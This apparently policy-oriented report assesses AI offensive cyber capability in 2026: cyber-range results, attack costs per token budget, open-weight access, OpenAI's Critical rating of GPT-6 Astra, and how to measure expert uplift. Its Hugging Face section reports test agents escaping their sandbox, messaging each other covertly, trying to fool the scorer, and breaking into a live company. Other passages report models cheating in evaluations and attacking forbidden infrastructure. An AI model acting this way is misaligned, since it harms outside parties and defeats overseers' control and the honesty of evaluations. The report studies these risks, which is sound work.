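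The Zero Energy results are much less ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 out of 12 runs, so its true success rate is probably above 78%, since at that rate it would solve all 12 only about one time in 20. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6 Astra's one unfinished run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

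Results went from no solves to a solve in every completed run within one generation of models, from GPT-5.6 Sol in July to GPT-6 Astra in September. Some of that jump may come from better reliability at each step, which compounds over a long attack. If an attack had 20 steps, a model that passed each step 80% of the time would finish about 1% of its runs, while one that passed each step 99% of the time would finish 82%. Sol may have been closer to success than its score suggests. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reported that, according to AISI, Sol might solve the range with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

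But AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. No model had done this in AISI's earlier ranges. A model can get through The Last Ones by recognising known weaknesses and using known methods in the right order. That was apparently not enough on Zero Energy, where nobody had planted an attack path.

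GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks apart from GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solve, so the median cost fell by about 60% between the two models.

### Tokens as an attacker's budget

An attacker who pays for more tokens gives the model more time to look around, test ideas and recover from mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing models over a wide range of budgets. Results at each budget indicate what attackers with similar resources could achieve.

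Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, has measured how much a model's token budget changes its results. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ten professional security experts took part in the study. With 2 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had horizons of roughly three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed.

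Lyptus found that horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 1.8 doublings, would take about ten months. By this measure, an attacker who spent five times as much on tokens in early 2026 could do roughly what an attacker with the smaller budget could do only at the end of the year.

That probably overstates the effect of the budget, because the rerun also gave the model a second chance. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at a task and the extra tokens made no difference. Rerunning only the failures would still raise its measured success rate to 75%. A cleaner comparison would give the model the same number of attempts at each budget.

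AISI's own tests leave little doubt that the token budget matters, though. AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Models also got further on The Last Ones with larger budgets.

The runs cost little. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. The Zero Energy medians work out to about $2.30 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. The table applies these two rates to each token budget and compares the resulting costs with the $1,000 that RAND allows for an operation at OC1, its lowest level. The costs are rough because prices depend on how a run uses its tokens.

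| Tokens per attempt | Cost at the Opus 4.6 rate | Cost at the GPT-6.2 Astra rate | Attempts for $1,000 at the Astra rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1.70 | $4.60 | 217 |
| 10 million | $8.50 | $23 | 43 |
| 100 million | $85 | $230 | 4 |

Every attacker on RAND's scale can afford at least a few attempts at each of these budgets. Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) called AISI's 100-million-token budget lofty and said that not every attacker has that much to spend. That seems wrong for a single attack on a single company, since a hobbyist who can pay for a games console can pay for the median Zero Energy run. The attacker would also have enough time, because RAND allows an OC1 attacker several days and GPT-6 Astra's median run took less than two.

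Money matters more when runs often fail, because the average cost of a success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. Kimi K3 solved The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If each run costs about $46, which is AISI's estimate for a similar model, a solve would cost about $460 on average. That is still within an OC1 budget, but it assumes that the attacker can start afresh each time. AISI can reset its range after a failure, whereas a real company may notice the first attempt and change its passwords before the second.

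Larger budgets would also matter if models kept making progress well beyond 100 million tokens. AISI expects this to some extent, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. An OC3 group, with up to $1 million, could pay for more than 4,000 runs of that length at the Astra rate, or for a few runs hundreds of times longer. The longer runs may be the better use of the money against one difficult network. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several independent attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in an environment that changes as it acts. Their comparison covered programming and mathematics and left out the cyber tests, but a network also changes as a model attacks it.

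Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that everyone should start planning for a world in which a state or criminal group's hacking is limited more by how many tokens it can use than by how many hackers it employs. This already looks plausible for the part of an attack that AISI tests, because a run needs no skilled labour once it starts and another run costs a few hundred dollars. Whether it holds for a whole campaign depends on how much staff time the other parts take.

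### Who can get the model

With costs this low, access to the model is the stronger barrier. AISI tested all three models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and says in *Safety overview* (2026) that it significantly strengthened its protections for the release.

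A long attack may also be harder to get past safeguards than a single question. A chatbot that answers one harmful request has already helped the attacker, but a 15-hour attack involves thousands of actions, so the developer has many chances to detect it and close the account before it finishes. Hackers do get past safeguards, but AISI's runs don't show how often they could keep an unauthorised attack going to the end.

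Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot watch what users do or withdraw the model later. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, performed as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on simulated networks as those released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus estimated a gap of 5.7 months for an older model, GLM-5.

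Open-weight users also have a price advantage. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model it tested. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker, and got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released its weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Kimi K3 solved The Last Ones once, which put it only about three months behind Mythos Preview, but its average of 17 steps was closer to that of Opus 4.6, which was then five months old.

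The gap is uneven across tasks, which neither figure shows. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI also gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and asked for working exploits. The best models reached full control, where the attacker can run any code, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Zero Energy required a kind of original experiment that no earlier range had, so open-weight models may take longer to catch up on it than they did on The Last Ones.

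The NCSC puts the lag at four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI's gap of four to seven months, counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September, would put comparable open models between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the past gap does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps of 2026. If they do, a person with little skill will be able to use this ability without defeating anyone's safeguards. The NCSC had already judged, in its assessment of the threat up to 2027, that AI intrusion tools were highly likely to spread to a wider range of states and other attackers.

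### What the ranges leave out

Like the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder, though its machines had automatic protection. The results therefore do not show whether the models could stay hidden.

In Irregular's separate evaluation, which used short exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, but only 52% in evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% in evasion. If those exercises are a fair guide, Astra, which solved Zero Energy, was hardly better at avoiding detection than Sol, which failed.

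Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. The median run took about 15 hours, which would give a company with round-the-clock monitoring a fair chance of reacting in time. The fastest run was short enough to start after one working day ended and finish before the next began.

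The models also started from an easier position than AISI had intended. A fault in the range's router let them reach protected internal services from their own machine without first breaking into the network's internet-facing computers. AISI says this amounts to "assumed compromise", in which the intruder is already partly inside, although the models still had no passwords. The other two ranges also begin after the intruder has gained access, so none of the three demonstrates a complete break-in from the internet. AISI plans to fix the fault and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

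Some of Zero Energy's defences were weaker than a careful company's would be. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026, so they were more than two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Zero Energy therefore falls somewhat short of a strict definition of a hardened target, which may help explain why AISI saw the network compromised every time while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

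Zero Energy is a simple network that lacks weaknesses common in real companies, such as employees who reuse passwords or click on bad links, and forgotten old servers. The NCSC thinks the range may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But most companies rely on cloud services for logins and security, which the range does not have, so a model's success on the range does not carry over directly to a company whose accounts are all in the cloud.

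It is also unclear what should count as a solve. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a defect in the simulation may show real ingenuity, but a real company would not have the same defect. The router fault is a mild example. The models used an opening the designers had not intended, but real companies also have misconfigured routers, so this opening is more realistic than most.

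### What follows for each kind of attacker

Because the models got only an objective, the Zero Energy result indicates that a novice with an unrestricted copy of either Astra model and a way into a similar, unwatched network would probably gain administrative control of it. In December 2026, most novices have neither the model nor the access. The RAND retest suggests that installing an agent is the easier step. Getting into the network is harder, and AISI's ranges provide no evidence on whether a model can do that for them.

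For now, a novice who relies on open-weight models can use something like Kimi K3, which occasionally completes an attack on a small simulated network full of planted weaknesses. Some real networks are about as poorly secured, but people with ordinary hacking tools can already break into many of those.

A criminal group is better placed to use the result. It may already have stolen passwords, or can buy access to a company from other criminals, so a test that begins inside the network matches its situation fairly well. An extortion gang also usually wants administrative control before it locks a victim's computers, although it still has to steal the data, disable the backups and collect the money. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A gang can look for those networks and does not need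 to break into the well-run ones.

It is less clear how much such a group gains. No team of professionals attempted Zero Energy without AI, so uplift can't be calculated. According to Infobae, two of the three models finished much faster than AISI's human evaluators had expected, which suggests that they save skilled people a lot of time. But a forecast is a poor substitute for timing people on the same network, and AISI's forecasts about this range had already been wrong.

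If a model can take over the network alone, a state's specialists using the same model should manage at least as much, and AISI says that a human steering the agent could improve the results. A state can also run open-weight models on its own computers, build its own, or try to steal a better one, so the safeguards on public versions protect less against it. However, leading state groups could already break into many corporate networks before these models existed. They often need to remain unnoticed in a well-defended network for months, and a run that ends when the model recovers a password does not test that.

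## Zero-day research without human guidance: GPT-6 Astra

AISI's ranges test whether a model can cross a company's network. Getting into a well-run network from outside often takes a zero-day. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had the model look for zero-days in a browser and an operating system, and barred its experts from helping. Astra succeeded against both and became the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability.

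### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can reach the "High" level in cybersecurity, which concerns bottlenecks to scale, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. OpenAI has in mind a much larger volume of the attacks that already happen. High is therefore mostly about the labour limit, and it implies an attacker who can already break into systems but runs out of staff time.

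A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. One is to find zero-days of all severity levels, and write working exploits for them, in many hardened and critical real-world systems without human intervention. The other is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI is worried about catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors", which presumably means any person, group or government able to act without anyone else's cooperation. The shortage of people who can do this kind of research would no longer limit such actors.

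Neither cybersecurity level specifies a type of attacker, although the biology levels in the same framework do. In biology, High concerns help for novices, and one way to reach Critical is to help an expert develop a new threat. Critical in cybersecurity is not specific to professionals, because "without human intervention" describes how the model works. A model that needs no help matters at least as much for attackers who lack the skill to help it.

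OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a level that was clearly about professionals. A model reached "Medium" if it made operators much more productive at key tasks, for example by saving them more than half their time. Testing that would have required comparing skilled people with and without the model. The 2025 version has no Medium level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, objected that AI could massively strengthen human attackers before it automated their work, and that the new High level might miss this. In a later post, OpenAI said High includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. That partly answers the objection, although the formal threshold doesn't contain the phrase.

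OpenAI also loosened the first condition for Critical. In 2023 it required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which no test of Astra comes close to showing. The 2023 definition of High covered high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, which fairly closely matches what OpenAI's experts saw Astra do. Astra might still have qualified as Critical under the 2023 text through the second condition, which has not changed. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording may soon change again.

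The tests behind the High level never matched its wording very well, because they measured whether a model could do a task, not how many operations one person could run with it. OpenAI used capture-the-flag exercises and a benchmark of known flaws, and retired both once models had saturated them.

### Two targets and no advice

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI gave its firm determination in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1, two days before the release.

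By then, the public benchmarks were of limited use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that Astra's remembering published flaws had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed Sol on these too, and it found and used two zero-days while working on them.

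In the expert-led assessments, Astra searched for unknown flaws in current software, where memory is much less of a problem. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding agent, with the target's source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts only supervised for safety and checked its exploits.

In the browser test, Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, the version people use. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The finished attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. To do that, it had to escape the browser's sandbox, the restricted area that keeps web content away from the rest of the machine.

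The operating-system test took less than 12 hours. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the kernel, the core of the system, and used them to go from an ordinary user account to full control. An attacker could use this exploit only if they could already run programs on the victim's machine, so it covers only the later part of a break-in. The browser exploit covers an earlier part, but OpenAI reported the two separately and did not describe a combined attack.

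Only the second browser result is evidence about a hardened browser. The correction between the two results was the only point where expert judgement changed the course of the work. The experts didn't tell Astra how to get past the protections that had been missing, so OpenAI's account of the research as autonomous still seems fair. A novice supervising the same run might have stopped after 29 hours with an exploit that failed on real browsers. But the novice would have discovered the failure on first trying the exploit and could have told the model to try again, so this step needed persistence more than expertise.

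OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts were made on either target, so the success rate is unknown. A model that succeeds every time and one that succeeds once in five attempts could both have produced these results, but the second would cost an attacker about five times as much per exploit. The card doesn't include the cost of the runs either.

Two targets are also weak evidence for the word "many" in the threshold, but OpenAI had broader evidence. In a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally, nearly all of which depended on zero-days, Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. Most of those programs are smaller than a browser, and OpenAI does not rely on them alone to keep its systems secure. Whether Astra meets the "many" criterion is therefore a judgement call, based on a couple of very difficult successes and a larger number of easier ones.

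The second condition, a complete attack from a high-level goal, had less support at release. The best evidence at the time came from Irregular's ten long attack scenarios, which Astra completed 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for Sol. AISI's result on Zero Energy three months later is stronger evidence, although that network wasn't quite a hardened target.

### What "hardened" covers

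Irregular's largest test of Astra seems at first to contradict OpenAI's results. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark built on real phones, databases, browsers and other current products. Each challenge specifies where the model starts, what tools and information it has, and what it must achieve, such as reading a protected file. Irregular plants no flaws for most challenges and doesn't tell the model how to reach the goal. The model proves it has succeeded by recovering a hidden marker that it could reach only by breaking the system's security.

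Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands by expected difficulty.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The bands are only a rough guide to difficulty. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy ones than on Medium or Hard ones. This is because the challenges use real systems, where nobody knows how difficult a flaw will be to find until someone finds it. The Elite result is also less conclusive than it looks, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each Elite challenge would still fail all seven about one time in 20.

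Even so, Irregular saw no successful attack on what it called "fully hardened targets". Different conditions may partly explain this, as the browser results suggest. OpenAI let Astra use the web and work on the browser for 41 hours in total, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The browser exploit that Irregular described worked with the sandbox switched off, so a real attack would have needed a further exploit to escape it. In OpenAI's test, Astra also escaped the sandbox.

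The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". A product is hardened if it is up to date, has its normal protections switched on and has survived years of attention from security researchers. A stable release of a major browser meets that description. A "fully hardened" target could be a whole system in which every layer is well defended, and the attacker has to start outside and reach something specific. Irregular doesn't define the phrase, but its difficulty estimates take into account the attacker's starting privileges, the likely number of steps and the strength of the defences. One of its phone challenges starts with only an incoming text message and ends with access that survives a restart.

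On this reading, both accounts are correct. Astra can break a hardened product when it has the source code and a favourable starting point, but Irregular did not see it get through a complete system with all its defences in place. Running the seven Elite challenges under OpenAI's conditions would show how much of the gap comes from time and tools rather than from the targets.

The relevant meaning depends on the harm. The whole-system meaning applies to a targeted intrusion, because a bank can survive a flaw in one product if its other defences hold. The single-product meaning applies to an attack on everyone who uses a certain browser, because the browser itself is the target. Whether Astra's exploits could be used in a worm is a separate question.

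OpenAI's threshold also refers to "critical systems", which could mean browsers and kernels, because so much depends on them, or the computers that run power stations. The expert-led tests cover only the first kind. They also had no defenders, so Astra's 52% on Irregular's evasion exercises remains the main evidence on whether it can avoid detection.

### Whether Critical is about novices or states

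In the expert-led tests, the experts gave the model no ideas and used no specially built agent, so the results reflect only the model's own contribution. They are good evidence of what a person with no relevant skill could obtain with the same access.

These tests do not measure how much further a skilled team could go with the model. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and says that longer runs, more training or different scaffolds could reveal more capability. Specialists could also finish work that the model leaves incomplete. Irregular's benchmark records such incomplete work. For example, a model may find a real flaw in a phone but fail the challenge because it cannot use the flaw to reach the required data. An experienced exploit developer might finish the job in a day. Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is therefore weak evidence about what a state unit could do with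 Astra, and research guided by people needs to be tested separately.

OpenAI did not have a team attack the same browser without AI for the same 41 hours, so how much the model would help professionals is unknown. Some teams might have needed months, while others might already have had a suitable exploit.

The Critical finding concerns both novices and state units. Astra's results are close to the best that a novice with unrestricted access could be expected to achieve, because the novice has little to add, and roughly the minimum for a state unit with the same access. OpenAI says it assessed both well-resourced actors and smaller operations, and considered whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires.

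Novices gain the most ability. Someone who could never have written a browser exploit could now get one by asking and waiting two days, though they would still have trouble using it. The most capable states already have zero-days, so they would mainly gain speed and a larger supply.

The largest practical change may be for groups in between, around OC2 and OC3 on RAND's scale. An extortion gang already has servers, targets and ways to collect money, but it probably doesn't employ anyone who can write a full browser exploit. An autonomous model would write it for them. This is a guess, because OpenAI's assessments included no real attackers, but it is based on which steps the model can do and which it leaves to its user.

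All of this assumes access to the model without its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is usable. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into prohibited cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. Other systems watch for misuse that the model doesn't refuse. A novice with an ordinary account therefore faces much stronger safeguards than were in place for the browser test, and so does the extortion gang unless it can take over a vetted user's account. OpenAI lists the theft of such accounts among the threats it plans for.

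### Hugging Face: an attack nobody ordered

The same abilities can cause harm even when no attacker has access to the model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had escaped from the test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. OpenAI was running the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products.

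In its technical report, OpenAI traced the episode partly to tasks that may have been impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They then used a zero-day in that store to reach the internet, where they found login details that people had accidentally made public. Using those details and further flaws, they got into Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

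Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, and that about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first said the agents were after the test's solutions. On either account, no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target or wanted anyone to attack it.

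The incident covers some of what OpenAI's later tests of Astra left out. The target was a live company, and OpenAI concluded that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without access to their source code. The incident is weaker evidence about hardened targets. OpenAI said the agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments", but exposed passwords are among the openings that RAND's experts considered available to every level of attacker. Hugging Face also detected and stopped the agents, though only after they had taken private data and code.

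This risk involves no human attackers to count, so an estimate has to start from the number of runs, how often a model goes beyond its instructions, and how much damage it can do when it does. If one run in 1,000 led to a serious attempt to break into an outside system, a developer that launched 50,000 runs would see about 50 attempts. Nearly all of them would fail if the model were weak. Autonomous tests such as the browser assessment are the right evidence for how much damage a model can do, because a misbehaving model also works without human guidance.

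Limiting who can use a model does not help much here, since the developer always has access. This is a good reason for the framework to require safeguards at the Critical level during development as well as before release. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, introduced stricter controls and then judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should now take place without live internet access, and that the company has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work.

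Measuring how often a model oversteps requires a different kind of test. After the incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting but forbidden infrastructure nearby. OpenAI reported that, without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack that infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but Astra may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On July 19, in a separate run, a research model from the same family as Astra had used keys left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal package store. OpenAI had trained that model differently in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour.

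## Zero-day research steered by experts

OpenAI barred its experts from giving Astra any ideas, but an attacker with skilled staff would want those staff to help. Rapid7, a security company, has described how its researchers worked with an AI agent in early 2026 to look for a way into Microsoft SharePoint, which many organisations use to store and share internal documents.

### 120 hours of agent time on SharePoint

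Rapid7 wanted to know whether a publicly available model could find and exploit zero-days in a hard target. Its *CVE-2026-63520* (2026) reports that the project found two new flaws that, used together, let an attacker run code on a SharePoint server without logging in. Rapid7 told Microsoft about them in May, and Microsoft fixed one in July and the other in August.

The first round of work, in January, produced no significant findings. The researchers spent it setting up their tools, working out which parts of SharePoint an outsider could reach, and bringing in what they knew from earlier projects. They also examined parts of the software by hand to give the model better context. They soon decided that a fully automated approach would not be enough, because too many of the agent's findings were doubtful or wrong. By March they had switched to a newer version of the model. They found the first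 flaw early that month and the second two weeks later.

The agent ran for 120 hours, in 96 sessions over 24 days, before the attack worked. It took about 80,000 actions, such as running a command or opening a file. The researchers sent it 256 prompts, an average of one every 28 minutes of agent time, or every 310 actions or so. The model therefore did nearly all of the searching, with people redirecting it roughly eleven times a day.

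Rejecting bad results may have been as valuable as steering the agent. The researchers reviewed its work constantly and threw out inaccurate findings. They also caught it cheating several times, for instance by using an administrator's login details that a real outsider wouldn't have. A novice could easily have mistaken one of those runs for a success.

The case doesn't show how much the model helped. Rapid7 reports how many hours the agent worked but not how many the researchers did. The model and the preparation both improved between January and March, so either could explain the success. Most importantly, nobody at Rapid7 attempted the same job without AI. Stephen Fewer, whom Rapid7 credits with the second flaw, is a very experienced researcher and might have found it without the model.

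Fewer entered the attack at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers break into current products within a time limit, and could not get it to work in time. Security Point Break (2026) reports that a researcher from another team, DEVCORE, broke into SharePoint the next day using two flaws and won $100,000. The two entries also differed in people and preparation, so they are not a fair comparison of work with and without AI. Fewer's failure does show that an exploit that works in the lab can still fail when it is needed.

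### Measuring what a model adds to an expert

Measuring expert uplift properly requires three groups: experts working alone, the model working alone, and experts working with the model. All three should attempt the same targets, which nobody should have solved before. Otherwise, the model may have been trained on a published solution, and the experts may have read it.

The uplift for a professional attacker is the difference between how well experts do with the model and without it. Comparing experts who have the model with the model working alone shows how much their expertise still adds. If it adds almost nothing, a novice with the same access could do about as well, and there is little reason to worry about experts in particular.

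The table gives an invented example of how an expert might spend time on one target.

| Stage | Expert alone | Expert with model |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the software fits together | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Search for possible flaws | 16 hours | 6 hours |
| Decide which findings are real | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Build a working exploit | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 20 hours |

In this example the model is good at the first two stages but can't tell real flaws from false ones. Working alone, it picks a false one every time and fails to exploit it, so it scores zero out of ten in an autonomous test. But it halves the time an expert needs for each exploit, so an expert who works 2,000 hours a year could finish 100 exploits instead of 50.

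The expert could instead spend the saved time on harder targets. If the model also halves the work on those, an expert with only 40 hours per target could break ones that would take 80 hours without it. The gain would then show up as a higher success rate or as harder targets, and the average time might not fall. A trial therefore has to record time, success and difficulty together.

In such a trial, an expert who has solved a target knows the answer, so each person can attempt it in only one arm, and researchers have to assign targets at random. Some targets may contain no flaw that anyone could find in a reasonable time, so researchers also have to set a time limit and count the failures. Comparing only the successful attempts, as RAND's speed figures for novices did, can make the help look smaller or larger than it is.

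Expert time is also expensive. Suppose that experts solve 30% of targets within 40 hours on their own and 60% with a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, each of the two human arms needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² ≈ 39 attempts.

Two arms of that size could take more than 3,100 hours, or over a year and a half of one person's full-time work, and detecting anything smaller than a very large effect would take many more attempts. The model-only arm could finish in days. This difference is probably a large part of why developers publish far more autonomous results than expert trials.

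### What trials with experts have found

No published trial appears to have run all three arms with professionals, current models and unsolved targets. Aguirre and colleagues designed the RAND trial to study attackers below expert level, so it doesn't fill this gap.

The closest study is on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. This is a routine part of looking for flaws in commercial software. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) gave two small programs to 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. Each person worked on both programs, with AI help on one chosen at random. The researchers graded each person's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken.

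The novices' rate nearly doubled with AI, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, which brought them level with the experts. The experts improved slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI sometimes harmed their work, especially when it reported vulnerabilities that did not exist.

This is evidence that experts gain less, but only under conditions that no longer apply. The models were from the era of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mostly answered requests about one function at a time, and the programs were small enough that experts spent an average of just over an hour on each. A model that can read code for 30 minutes without supervision can help much more with a project that takes weeks. The "novices" also had an average of two years' experience, so they were well ahead of true beginners.

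In October 2026, some of the same researchers gave the two programs to nine models working alone. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the ten best human performances on each program. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 all came within one point of the best humans on a seven-point scale. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the humans averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

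The two studies together come close to a three-arm trial of people alone, people with 2024 models, and 2026 models alone, but nobody has tested experts with the 2026 models. The human benchmark is also a little unclear, because the ten best came from all 48 participants and some of those ten probably had AI help.

Adding the missing arm, in which experts work with the model, would reveal little on these programs. The best humans averaged 6.7 out of 7 on one of them and GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8, so experts using the model could finish faster but could hardly score higher. Harder, unsolved targets would leave room for a difference in scores.

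The weaker models are more informative about steering. One open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 3.2 points on the first program when it had to find the relevant code itself, and 6.8 when Doria and colleagues put a readable version of the whole program in its prompt. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model barely used its tools before submitting an invented answer. A person watching those runs would have told the model to go back and look. So a model with a low score can still have a good deal of ability that an expert could draw out, much as in the invented example.

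Contests attract stronger players than most studies, but they don't assign AI at random. In NeuroGrid, the November 2025 contest in which the advantage of AI teams shrank near the top, the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* describes the AI teams as people working with agents, but at least one team was nearly autonomous. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) reported coming fifth without solving anything by hand. 0ca only started the agents and prompted them to try something new when they gave up. Because the contest mixes expert-steered and autonomous results, it can't show what the experts added.

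Developers have involved experts in their own tests, but mostly for other purposes. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon's security staff tried to guide the model into writing malware that would escape detection. The staff also had it search old versions of open-source software for flaws that the maintainers had since fixed. They concluded that the model's safeguards held up. This was a useful test of the safeguards, but the paper doesn't give the number of experts or the time they spent. The test also had no comparison group, which makes it difficult to judge whether the model meets Amazon's threshold of material uplift beyond other public tools.

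Experts mainly checked Claude Mythos Preview's work. According to WaveSpeed, contractors reviewed 198 of its vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. That suggests a professional could trust much of what the model reports and so save time, but nobody measured how much. Anthropic's system card for the model lists two human uplift trials in the biology section, while the cyber section lists benchmarks and external testing instead.

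Meta ran an early cyber trial with some security professionals for *CyberSecEval 3* in 2024. The trial used a Llama 3 model, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

### Why company thresholds mostly leave experts out

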